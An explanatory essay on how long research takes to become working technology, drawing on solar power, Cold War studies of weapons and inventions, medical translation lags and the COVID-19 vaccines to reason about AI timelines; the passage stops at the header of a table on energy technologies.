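# How long research takes to become working technology, and what that implies for AI timelines

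## What is a research lag, and why use one to forecast AI?

A research lag is the time between a specified milestone in research and a specified milestone in use, such as the time from the first paper about a drug to its first use in a patient. Historians, economists and medical researchers have measured lags for many kinds of invention and found that they range from a few years to most of a century.

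The figures matter for forecasts of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that companies train to predict text and then train further for conversation, reasoning and action. Some researchers expect this method to stop short of advanced AI, including Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. He considers LLMs useful but not a route to real intelligence, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). His new company, AMI, is building a different kind of system. If he is right about LLMs, someone will have to take another method from a paper to a working system, and forecasters would want to know how many years that takes.

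### Dating the solar cell

To measure a lag, researchers must define both its start and its end. They can start at conception (the first published or documented statement of an idea) or at first demonstration (the first working version, usually in a laboratory). They can end at first practical use (the first sale, approval or routine use outside research) or at widespread use (use by a large share of the eventual users), in which case they must specify how large a share. For their 2018 *Energy Policy* review, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues looked for agreed quantitative definitions of invention, market introduction and widespread commercialisation. They found none and wrote their own.

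The solar cell, which turns light directly into electricity, shows how much the choice matters. The U.S. Department of Energy's *solar timeline* credits the discovery of this photovoltaic effect to Edmond Becquerel, who noticed in 1839 that two metal electrodes in a conducting solution produced more electricity in the light. In 1876 William Grylls Adams and Richard Evans Day produced electricity by shining light on selenium, a solid, but selenium cells were too weak to run electrical equipment. Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson made the first cell that could, using silicon, at Bell Labs in 1954. It converted 4% of the light that fell on it, and Bell Labs later reached 11%.

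Sales followed almost at once. Western Electric began selling licences for silicon cells in 1955, and early products included a solar-powered dollar-bill changer. Hoffman Electronics released a commercial cell that was 2% efficient, according to PVResources' *Photovoltaics*. In 1958, the Vanguard I satellite used a small solar array to power its radios.

Yet Gross and colleagues date the market introduction of solar power to 1991. They wanted to know about electricity for the grid, so bill changers and satellites did not count. Their date marks the start of a German programme that paid 70% of the cost of rooftop systems and led to about 2,100 installations by 1995. Even with the question narrowed to grid power, 1991 is open to argument. By 1983, on the Department of Energy's timeline, a solar plant in California was feeding a utility's grid with enough power for at least 2,000 homes. Gross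 and colleagues set early demonstrations aside and followed one leading country for each technology, which for solar was Germany. (The German programme was itself partly a demonstration.)

Widespread use is even harder to date. Gross and colleagues put it at the year when a technology first reaches 20% of its peak installed capacity. For German solar, they took the peak to be the 2015 total of 39.3 gigawatts, which sets the threshold at 7.9 gigawatts. Germany passed that in 2009. But 2015 was the last year in their data, and any growth since then raises the peak and the threshold, which can make the date later. They acknowledge that the method makes lags look shorter for technologies whose markets are still growing. They also collected other researchers' definitions, including one from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who counts a new source as widely used once it supplies 25% of the world's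 energy. Solar power is far below that, so by his definition the solar cell's lag is not yet complete. Solar produced 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than ten times its 2015 output, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That is roughly 9% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of the energy supply.

Measured in years, the lags between these dates come out as follows.

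| Start | First sales (1955) | German grid market (1991) | Widespread use in Germany (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaic effect in a solution (1839) | 116 | 152 | 170 |
| Photovoltaic effect in selenium (1876) | 79 | 115 | 133 |
| Silicon cell (1954) | 1 | 37 | 55 |

The length of a research lag depends on which events you count from and to. The 1 in the bottom row measures how quickly a good prototype found a paying customer, while the 133 and the 170 measure how long a discovery in physics took to matter to a national grid. Gross and colleagues report 55 years because they count from the first laboratory test of a product, though they note that the science behind it is often decades older. The lag for AI also depends on the starting point. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, five years after the transformer, the network design LLMs use, and around seventy years after the first neural networks.

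### Priors and reference classes

A forecaster uses a record of past lags to set a prior, the probability she assigns before looking at evidence specific to the case. She first picks a reference class, a set of past cases that she thinks resemble the one she is forecasting. As a hypothetical example, if 3 out of 20 comparable technologies went from conception to first practical use within ten years, her prior that the next one will do so is about 15%. If she chooses a different 20 as a better comparison, and 10 of those made it within ten years, her prior is 50%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about which cases belong in the class. A new AI method is software that would run on existing chips, which suggests comparing it with earlier ideas in computing. But it is also an unproven answer to an open scientific problem, which makes it somewhat like a candidate drug.

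The alternative is to reason from the details of the present case, such as who is working on it, what the latest system can do, and what obstacles remain. For example, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a report on the company that makes the Claude models, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After reading it, Tom Davidson moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, as he explains in *Updates from METR report* (2026). His reasons were that AI was already better at that research than he had realised and was improving faster, and he did not rely on the history of other inventions.

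Past cases may resemble the present one only on the surface. Reasoning from the details of the present case has a different weakness, because those details are often incomplete and the people who hold them have interests of their own. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers who change their forecasts because of the report cannot check much of the evidence behind it. Most forecasters therefore combine the two approaches, starting from a prior based on past cases and adjusting it as far as they think the details warrant.

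A forecast can move further from the record of past research lags when there is more direct evidence about the technology itself. There is a great deal of such evidence for LLMs, since evaluators can give each new model a set of tasks and plot the results over time. A method that exists only in a handful of papers has no working system to test and no trend to extend. The record of past lags may then be much of the evidence available, which is the main reason to consult it.

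### Three waiting times

People who say that advanced AI is far off because it "needs a new paradigm" may be thinking of any of three waits: the time until researchers find the new idea, the time they then need to turn it into a working system, or the time that system takes to spread to most of the people and firms that will eventually use it.

Lag studies can measure only the second and third of these waits. The search for an idea such as the photovoltaic effect has no natural starting date, so studies measure from when the idea, or a prototype, already exists. A forecaster who applies a 30-year lag from the literature to an idea that nobody has had yet leaves out the search time. The opposite error is to add time for a search that is already over. LeCun's approach and several others have already been published, so if one of them turns out to be the right one, part of its lag has already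 passed.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the search for a major AI advance separately from its development. For the search, it uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that expects whatever has gone on for some time to go on for about as long again. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the essay's median estimate for the next advance of that size is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Both numbers match a common form of the rule, in which the chance of waiting more than *x* further years is 9/(9 + *x*), which is one half when *x* is 9 and three quarters when *x* is 3. For the development, the essay cites the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT and argues that most of that time went into scaling up. AI companies now have the computing power in place, so on this argument they could train a promising new design at full size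 almost immediately.

The estimates of search time and development time each rest on a single past example. The development estimate also assumes that scale was the main thing missing, and forecasters dispute whether even seven years would be enough to get from a new idea to advanced AI. The development time also comes on top of the search time. If researchers found the idea in 2029 and it took five years to become a successful product, as the transformer did, the system would arrive in 2034.

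Whether to count the last wait depends on what the forecaster wants to know. It counts in a forecast of effects on jobs or economic output, since those depend on how many people and firms use the technology. In a forecast of when advanced AI will exist, the lag ends at the first working system. A figure such as the 55 years for solar power is then too long, because the last 18 of those years are growth in the German market. But Gross and colleagues warn that research rarely stops when sales start, so the boundary between the two periods is not clean. In the 1970s, for example, long after the first commercial solar cells, Elliot Berman designed one that brought the price down from $100 a watt to $20. Solar power began to make sense for lighthouses, railway crossings and other places far from the grid only after that.

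### Where AI stands in December 2026

LLM-based systems are advancing fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months. The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models are doing less well at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. AI is also speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)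 describes METR's report on Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The report also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions the trend lines by comparing extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

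With LLMs advancing at this pace, another method's research lag affects when advanced AI arrives only if LLM progress stalls before reaching it or the other method overtakes LLMs while they are still improving. If LLMs stalled, the date would depend on how far along the alternatives were and how quickly researchers could finish them. To overtake LLMs, another method would need a lag short enough for it to reach advanced AI first.

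## What did the first lag studies measure, and why did they disagree?

In the 1960s two US government agencies studied where new technology comes from and reached nearly opposite answers. The Defense Department found almost no recent curiosity-driven science behind its weapons. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of that science, sponsored a study that found it made up most of the research behind a set of civilian inventions. Both studies used backward tracing, which means starting from a successful technology and looking for the research it drew on. The agencies mainly wanted to know which research deserved the credit, and the lag figures were a by-product.

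### Project Hindsight

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 weapons and other military systems. Seven were missiles, including Polaris and two generations of Minuteman. The rest included torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a radar, a night-vision scope, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. The Pentagon wanted to know how much these systems owed to recent research, who had paid for it, and what kind of management made it useful.

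For each system, a team of experienced scientists and engineers listed the components, materials and techniques that the system's predecessor lacked. The team asked the current user of each item where it had come from, followed up the document or person the user named, and kept asking until they reached whoever had the idea first. They counted each step that added new knowledge as an "event", meaning a novel idea together with the work that tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events in total. They thought an exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

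The simplest case was a new howitzer that was light enough for a helicopter to carry and had about 40% more range than the old one. Five to seven events accounted for the improvement, including better steel, a way of welding aluminium and advances in propellant manufacture. Going from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II took about 50 events.

The teams limited how far back they looked. If the older weapon had used a cruder form of some technology, they traced it back only to that weapon's development, generally after 1945. Otherwise, they went back to about 1945. For science, they accepted some events from as early as 1935. Most of the systems date from the late 1950s and early 1960s, so the window was roughly 20 years for technology and up to 30 for science.

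The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering classed 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9%, or about 64, as science, even with the longer window for science. In 98% of the science events, the scientist had a practical problem in mind, so only about one event in the study came from someone who mainly wanted to extend knowledge.

The report also gives lags for two kinds of research. "Directed" basic research, which scientists do to solve an assigned problem, reached systems development about nine years after conception. Some "undirected" research took 20 years or more, but that figure rests on very few events and is close to the limit of the period studied. The study excluded ideas much older than that, so it could not have found lags of 40 or 50 years, however common they were. The nine-year figure is also an average over only the ideas recent enough to be included.

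### TRACES

An interim version of the Hindsight report circulated in 1966 and alarmed supporters of basic research. The NSF paid for a reply, IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). The researchers set no 20-year limit, and some of their events date from the 1850s.

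They sorted events into three classes. Nonmission research was a search for knowledge without special regard for its use. Mission-oriented research gathered information for a specific application, before anyone had built a prototype. Development and application covered building the prototypes and engineering the product.

The traced history of ferrites begins in 1895 with work on the chemistry of crystals. Later work, with gaps of many years, took place in telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, at company laboratories and public institutions around the world. Activity peaked in the 1930s, when researchers developed several kinds of ferrite. Ferrites were first used commercially in computers in the early 1950s, where the tracing ends. The lag was therefore more than 55 years if counted from 1895, but about 20 if counted from the 1930s.

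Across the five innovations, the IIT Research Institute classed about 70% of events as nonmission research. Nonmission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, while mission-oriented research was most common in the last ten years before it. Development and application came last by definition. The table shows how the events in the two research classes were spread over time.

| Years before the innovation | Nonmission research | Mission-oriented research |
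|---|---|---|
| More than 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 to 30 | 40% | 16% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% | 24% |
| Less than 10 | 15% | 38% |

The peak is the period when most of the background science took place, so it should not be read as a lag of 20 to 30 years. Nobody studying crystals in 1895 had proposed a computer memory, so that work came before the conception of the product. The researchers examined the time from conception to demonstration separately.

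### Dating conception and realisation

In 1973 the research organisation Battelle produced a follow-up for the NSF, *Interactions of Science and Technology in the Innovative Process*. Battelle's researchers also looked back much further than 20 years and gave early science more weight than the Pentagon had. They dated each innovation's first conception and first realisation. The interval between these dates is closer to what a forecaster needs than a chart of every contributing discovery, because it starts when someone has the idea for the technology itself.

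A textbook chapter, *How Is Science Done?*, uses the same two kinds of date for 18 products. These are some of them.

| Product | Conception | Realisation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays in medicine | December 1895 | January 1896 | 0.08 |
| Instant camera | 1945 | 1947 | 2 |
| Video tape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |
| Nylon | 1927 | 1939 | 12 |
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
| Nuclear energy | 1919 | 1945 | 26 |
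| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |
| Photography | 1782 | 1838 | 56 |

The mean lag for all 18 is 19 years, and the median is between 15 and 16. The spread is more informative than either, because the lags range from one month to 56 years even though the list includes only successes. The dates can also be disputed in the same ways as those for the solar cell. The 1945 entry for nuclear energy must refer to the atomic bomb, because the first nuclear power stations opened in the 1950s.

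The interval for the video tape recorder, which is also a TRACES case, is only six years. A tracing of the same machine also includes the earlier research that made the idea possible, so it can cover many decades without contradicting the six-year figure.

### How the rules produced opposite answers

The usual explanation for the disagreement is the time window, which the TRACES figures can roughly test. Out of every 100 events, about 70 were nonmission research, and 70% of those happened more than 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would leave 21 of them. Of the other 30 events, between 19 and 30 would remain, depending on how many were late development work. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

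That is a large drop, but the result is still far above one event in 710. The Pentagon's teams also allowed science a window of more than 20 years, so the calculation probably exaggerates the window's effect. Most of the gap must have other causes.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of technologies. The Pentagon's teams compared each weapon with an earlier one that did a similar job and counted only what was new, so they left out any science that both weapons relied on. A comparison of two howitzers would count better steel and propellant, but not the chemistry and mechanics behind both guns. The NSF's contractor chose inventions that were new in kind, so there was much less shared science to leave out. Two of the five, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, were also tools for scientists, so their histories naturally include a lot of science.

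Different definitions also widened the gap between the results. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering counted research as mission-oriented if it addressed an identifiable general problem, while TRACES required a specific application. Suppose a physicist in the 1930s was looking for magnetic materials that waste less energy, with no particular device in mind. The Pentagon's teams could have called that work mission-oriented, and the NSF's contractor could have called it nonmission. The contractor also let a separate group of researchers classify the events for each innovation, under less detailed rules than the Pentagon's. A different reading of the categories might have brought the two results much closer.

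Both sets of percentages also count every event equally, although some discoveries matter far more than others. The Pentagon's researchers defended equal weights by arguing that the transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. This is a fair point about a single missile, which needs all its parts. It works less well for research as a whole, because the transistor made thousands of other devices possible and an improved capacitor did not. The same researchers found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way of doing something, and these were the thermal battery and the transistor with its related solid-state devices.

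### Did each sponsor get the answer it wanted?

Both agencies had money at stake. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the NSF of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis by the Defense Department. The charge has some support. NSF staff worked closely with the contractor on TRACES, and one purpose of the project was to validate the theory that innovation sits on a broad pyramid of research. Its five cases were also too few and too unusual to represent technology in general.

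But the Pentagon was not neutral. The preface to its report estimates that the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1946 and 1963, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. From those figures, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reasoned that about 40% of the knowledge in the department's weapons might have come from research that others had paid for. The study's figure was 5%. The preface then says that the department will keep asking for the money it needs.

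Other findings were awkward for the Pentagon, because it was a major funder of undirected research and its own study had found little direct use for that research in weapons. When a draft circulated among federal agencies, officials at the NSF and the Office of Science and Technology objected to the passage on basic science, and the Pentagon rewrote it. The draft had called the contribution of recent undirected research very small, while the new version emphasised that science contributed most when it had a practical aim.

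At least one contractor, Battelle, worked for both the military and the NSF. Before its NSF work, it wrote a supplement to Hindsight at the request of the Army Missile Command, *A review of the research origins of the LANCE weapon system*. It seems more likely that each sponsor's question shaped its answer than that anyone falsified a result. The Pentagon asked what recent research had added to a weapon, a sensible question for an agency deciding how to spend next year's budget. The NSF asked what an invention had ultimately depended on, which requires looking further back.

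Each method is defensible on those terms. For many of the Pentagon's systems, the teams found fewer events as they looked back more than five years before development began, which suggests that a longer window would have added few events of the same kind. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because older work was bound to be harder to find. The teams relied on people's memories and old files, and they found more events when the people involved were easy to reach.

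Some of the best evidence for the longer view comes from the Pentagon's own data. Fewer than 16% of the technology events drew on science done after 1935. The others came from nineteenth-century theory, from trial and error, or from inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Engineers constantly used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but the study's window excluded them. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this and warned readers against drawing conclusions about the value of the whole stock of knowledge. It doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing quantum theory.

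### From tracing to forecasting

The two sides therefore disagreed less about the historical facts than their percentages suggest. Both accepted that modern technology uses old science, and that much directed work comes between the science and the product. Backward tracing is good at establishing such connections. For example, the crystal chemistry of 1895 contributed to computer memory, and a study that traced back only to 1945 would have missed it.

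Tracing a successful product back to the research behind it cannot tell a forecaster how likely new research is to lead to a product. Someone who had just made a new magnetic compound in 1935 would have wanted to know how many compounds like it became products, and how soon. The history of ferrites includes only the materials that led to the successful product and omits others of the same age that led nowhere, a problem known as selection on success. Extending the tracing back to 1850 would add more of the research behind the same success but no failures. To find the odds, researchers have to start with a set of ideas that looked promising at the time and follow all of them forward, as some medical researchers later did.

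## How long does medical research take to reach patients?

The usual answer is 17 years, a figure from a paper that Balas and Boren published in 2000. Health researchers still repeat it often. In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) looked at 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cite the paper and found that 77 cite it for the 17-year figure. Most of the studies behind such figures start from successful treatments and work backwards, as the Pentagon and the NSF did with weapons and inventions, but one group followed a set of promising papers forward.

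### Where the 17 years comes from

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on time lags in health research. Three of them arrived at 17 years, but each measured something different. Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to use in practice. Grant and colleagues traced the research behind five advances in the care of newborn babies through four generations of papers, each citing the one before. The four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant (a substance that helps premature babies breathe), 21 years for intravenous feeding and 17 years for the other three advances. Wratschko gave a range of 10 to 17 years from the discovery of a drug to its sale, so 17 is the upper limit, not an average.

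Balas and Boren reached their figure by adding average times for separate stages, taken from separate studies. One of those studies had reported a range of 6 to 13 years. When Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the total ran from 17 to 23 years. They also suspect that estimates cluster around 17 years because citation indexes, archives and people's memories don't go back far enough to capture longer lags. The Pentagon's 20-year limit had a similar effect on its study of weapons.

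In the second half of their 2000 paper, Balas and Boren report a less often quoted measurement of their own. They looked at how long nine clinical practices took, after a landmark study, to reach half of the patients who should receive them. Use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and 50 divided by 3.2 gives 15.6 years. This assumes steady growth, although new practices often spread slowly at first and faster later. Thomson and colleagues point out that the 15.6 years consist of 6.3 years for the evidence to reach reviews and textbooks and 9.3 years, about 60% of the total, for doctors to adopt practices that already worked.

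Other lags in the 2011 review vary widely, mainly because they start and end at different events.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of clinical testing | US approval of the drug | 7.5 |
| First synthesis of the chemical | US approval of the drug | 11.5 |
| Research that made the drug possible | Drug on the market | 11 to 67, mean 28 |
| Publication of any research a UK guideline cites | Publication of the guideline | 0 to 49, median 8 |
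| Publication of a heart-attack trial | Expert recommendation | 6 to 13 |

Only one of the 23 papers measured the full time from research to use by doctors. Many of the others stopped at a guideline or at regulatory approval, because those events have clear dates. But doctors may ignore a guideline for years, or start using a treatment long before a guideline exists. Doctors gave heart-attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years without any evidence that it worked.

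The estimated return on medical research depends on the lag assumed. In one estimate for British heart disease research, a 17-year lag gave an annual return of 9% from better health. A 10-year lag would have raised that to 13%, and a 25-year lag would have cut it to 6%.

### Is the figure out of date?

Thomson and colleagues argue that a number from 2000 predates smartphones, social media and most of the organisations that now help hospitals adopt new treatments. Some recently measured delays are shorter. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* covers 22 treatments that entered German cancer guidelines between 2022 and 2024. On average, they took about nine years from the start of the first human trial to a recommendation. Where the recommendation rested on a phase III trial, the large final test of whether a treatment works, it came only 1.7 years after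 the trial was published. That compares with 6 to 13 years for the heart-attack trials, which date from 1966 to 1992. The two samples cover different diseases, though, and the German one includes only treatments that reached a guideline.

Measurements of the full lag, up to use by patients, have changed less. Khan and colleagues found lags of 13 to 21 years, with an average of 15, for five cancer control practices, including mammography and advice to quit smoking, according to *So what?*, a review of research on putting evidence into practice.

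Measuring the lag the same way every few years would show whether it is shrinking. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) published a plan for a repeatable method in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach*. They will take 159 articles on trials of anaemia drugs for kidney patients and find the first guideline recommendation that used each trial's results. They chose articles already known to have informed a guideline, so this first sample leaves out trials whose results no guideline has used yet. Their procedure can handle such trials, and they say future samples will need it to.

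### Counting from the first papers on a drug's target

All of these lags depend on someone's judgement about when the research began. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Most modern drugs act on a particular molecule in the body or in a germ, known as the drug's target. For each target, they counted the papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, and fitted a curve to the running total:

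log *N* = log *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *N* is the number of papers published by year *t*, *L* is the number at which the curve levels off, *r* sets how fast it climbs, and *t*₀ is the year of its midpoint. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the number of papers by the same factor, the curve looks like a stretched S. The "initiation" point is where the climb speeds up most sharply, and the "established" point is where it slows most sharply. They fall 1.32/*r* years before and after the midpoint, respectively.

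Suppose a target will eventually have 10,000 papers. On this curve, it reaches initiation with about 7 papers and the established point with about 1,400, when 86% of the papers are still to come. By then, the literature has stopped multiplying at its early pace. McNamee and colleagues suggest that this slowdown comes when scientists have answered many of the basic questions about the target.

They applied the method to 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2014. They could not identify a target for 17, and the papers on another 19 did not fit the curve, which left 102. The median initiation date was 1974. From initiation, the median time was 25 years to the established point, 28 or 29 years to the first human trials and 36 years to approval. Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, is a typical case. Research on its target began to grow quickly in 1976,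 when geneticists were first looking for the inherited cause of the disease, and the FDA approved the drug in 2012. Sofosbuvir, for hepatitis C, was approved 27 years after its initiation date of 1986, around the time researchers first isolated the virus.

The trials took a median of eight years. Someone forecasting AI might subtract those years because software needs no clinical trials, though it may face similar delays. That would still leave 28 years.

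### Does a drug have to wait for the science?

None of the 102 drugs received approval before its target reached the established point. Drugs that entered trials after that point spent an average of 8.5 years in them, compared with 11.5 years for drugs that entered earlier. McNamee and colleagues think this suggests that development goes better once the underlying science is mature, but they caution that their data do not prove causation.

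The three-year difference is weak evidence, because much of it could come from the choice of drugs. The typical target in the sample became established in about 2000. If a drug for such a target entered trials before 2000 and won approval in 2010 or later, it must have spent more than ten years in trials, whatever the state of the science. A drug that entered in 2005 could have spent at most nine years in trials without missing the 2014 cutoff.

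Earlier work by the same group is more persuasive because it included failures. Companies that tried to develop antibody drugs and gene therapies early in those fields' growth failed every time, and the successful products entered trials only as the fields approached the established point. Research on similar targets can also help with a new one. Four of the 102 drugs won approval within five years of the established point, and two of them, denosumab and ruxolitinib, act on members of large protein families that other drugs had already targeted successfully.

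Using the same curve to estimate how far a young research field has to go would be useful, but it is difficult because the established point depends on where the curve levels off. While the number of papers is still growing rapidly, curves that level off at many different points fit the data about equally well. McNamee and colleagues have not tested whether their model can predict anything in advance.

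### A 12-year gap between two start dates

Eder and colleagues studied first-in-class drugs, meaning the first to act on a given target or biological pathway, that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2013. They found a median of 22 years from the publication that made it possible to start looking for a drug to the drug's approval. That is 14 years shorter than the median from the S-curve. McNamee and colleagues compared start dates for the drugs in both studies and found that their own were 12 years earlier on average, so the choice of start date explains most of the gap.

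Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001, shows what can happen in those extra years. In 1960 researchers found an abnormal chromosome in patients' blood cells. In 1973 they worked out that it formed when two chromosomes exchanged pieces, and in 1985 they identified the resulting protein, which chemists could then try to block. Eder and colleagues count from 1985, which gives a lag of 16 years, while counting from the discovery of the chromosome would give 41. Nobody in 1960 could have proposed a drug like imatinib, so 1985 is much closer to conception. The 22-year figure is the better comparison for a forecaster assessing a specific published proposal. The 36-year figure suits a field that has promising findings but no clear idea yet of what to build.

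Even "target discovery" can refer to different starting points. *Precision cardiovascular medicine* gives an average of only 9.1 years from target discovery to launch for innovative medicines, with a range of 5 to 20. The average may be this short because the count starts when a company begins its own research on a target, which can be long after the first paper about it.

The time from first trial to approval is much more stable. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies whose drugs won approval between 2017 and 2023. The median time to approval was 13.5 years from the company's first financing and 7.9 years from the start of human trials. The second figure is almost exactly the eight years in the S-curve study.

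All of these medians leave out failures, which are common. *Precision cardiovascular medicine* reports that about 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval.

### Stages that overlap

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, reconstructed seven cases from heart disease and mental health in detail. They traced each case from "discovery", which they defined as the moment when someone chose a clear treatment or measure for testing, until the UK began a national effort to introduce it.

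| Case | Years from discovery to first human research | Years from discovery to UK introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Early intervention for schizophrenia | 6 | 18 |
| Olanzapine (antipsychotic drug) | 4 | 20 |
| Amlodipine (blood-pressure drug) | 3 | 23 |
| Screening for swollen abdominal arteries | 0 | 26 |
| Smoking and ill health, to a ban on TV advertising | 12 | 26 |
| Smoking and ill health, to a wider advertising ban | 12 | 54 |
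| Passive smoking, to widespread smoking bans | 14 | 39 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 48 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 49 |

Smoking has three rows because the researchers tried two starting points and, for one of them, two end points. Every lag is longer than 17 years. Hanney and colleagues explain that some of the studies behind the 17-year figure averaged over all the research a guideline cites, much of it recent, while their own study went back to the beginning of each treatment.

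In every case, more than half of the time came after human research had begun. Amlodipine took six years to get from discovery to the start of its phase III trials, then another 17 to reach national introduction, although doctors could already prescribe it for part of that time. Some of the delay came from the health system rather than the science. The body that writes England's treatment guidelines did not exist until 1999, and cognitive behavioural therapy spread slowly because the health service had too few trained therapists.

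Other delays were worthwhile. Screening for swollen arteries leads some men to have dangerous surgery for a swelling that would never have burst, and only a large trial lasting years could show whether screening did more good than harm.

Hanney and colleagues also found that stages of research often overlap, so they measured each stage only until work on the next one began. For example, a preliminary study of artery screening started in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first large randomised trial began in 1989, so they counted the preliminary stage as five years, not seven. Adding up the full length of each stage, as estimates built from separate averages can do, would count the two overlapping years twice.

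### The COVID-19 vaccines

Vaccines typically take more than ten years to develop. A Chinese team published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and that December the FDA authorised two vaccines for emergency use. Both used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The body's cells use the mRNA to make the virus's "spike" protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. *Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines* found that research and development took about one-sixteenth as long for COVID-19 vaccines as for the other vaccines it covered.

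In June 2020, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues asked in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* whether getting from research to a vaccine in use could take 17 months instead of 17 years. They explained that drug companies normally finish one stage before starting the next because each stage costs more than the last and most candidates fail. Working on several stages at once saves time but wastes money whenever an early stage goes badly. In 2020, governments and charities covered much of that cost, and COVID-19 projects got priority for funding, ethical review and regulatory advice.

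Developers could then do many things in parallel. Moderna initially skipped one stage of animal testing and began testing its vaccine in people two months after the sequence came out. Researchers at Oxford University obtained ethical approval for their first human trial while they were still doing laboratory and animal work. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes how companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and started large-scale manufacturing before the trials finished. GAO concluded that development otherwise followed traditional practices.

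None of this would have worked so quickly without research from long before 2020. After another coronavirus caused the SARS outbreak of 2003, several groups worked on vaccines and identified the spike protein as a promising target. According to *COVID-19 Vaccination*, those projects stopped because SARS had killed only about 800 people and other diseases seemed more urgent. A lack of demand, rather than scientific difficulty, caused that part of the lag.

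The mRNA technology took even longer. Katalin Karikó and others worked on it for years at American universities and were often discouraged, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*. Researchers had to stop the molecule from breaking down, and they spent decades developing lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fatty capsules that carry it into cells. *Microfluidic and Turbulent Mixing for mRNA LNP Vaccines* notes that by 2017 a team had published results from an mRNA influenza vaccine in humans. The US government had spent $337 million on the key components before the pandemic, according to a study of grants dating back to 1985 covered in CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development of mRNA*.

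The lag for the mRNA vaccines is therefore 11 months from the virus's sequence, 3 years from the published influenza results, 17 years from the SARS outbreak, or about 35 years from the start of the grant study's period. The 11 months measure how fast companies could target a new virus with a technology that already worked in people. Fred Ledley, one of the researchers behind the S-curve model, attributes the speed to the range of established technologies that companies could draw on, and Medical Economics' *Billions in NIH funding enabled COVID-19 vaccines* notes that mRNA had become established only very recently. If the pandemic had come ten years earlier, the same money and urgency might not have produced an mRNA vaccine in a year.

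The number of attempts also helped. Hanney and colleagues noted in June 2020 that 78 vaccine projects had been active worldwide by April. About 90% of vaccine candidates usually fail, but with so many teams working at once, the first success was likely to come much sooner than any one team could expect its own.

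## Why do some physical technologies take 20 years and others 70?

Televisions and power stations need no clinical trials, but many of them have taken as long as drugs to come into use. Gross and colleagues, who arrived at 55 years for solar power, applied the same method to 12 other technologies. They counted from the first laboratory prototype to 20% of peak use. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 for the LCD television to 69 for the car.

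| Technology and market | Prototype | On the market | Widespread | Years to market | Years to spread | Total |
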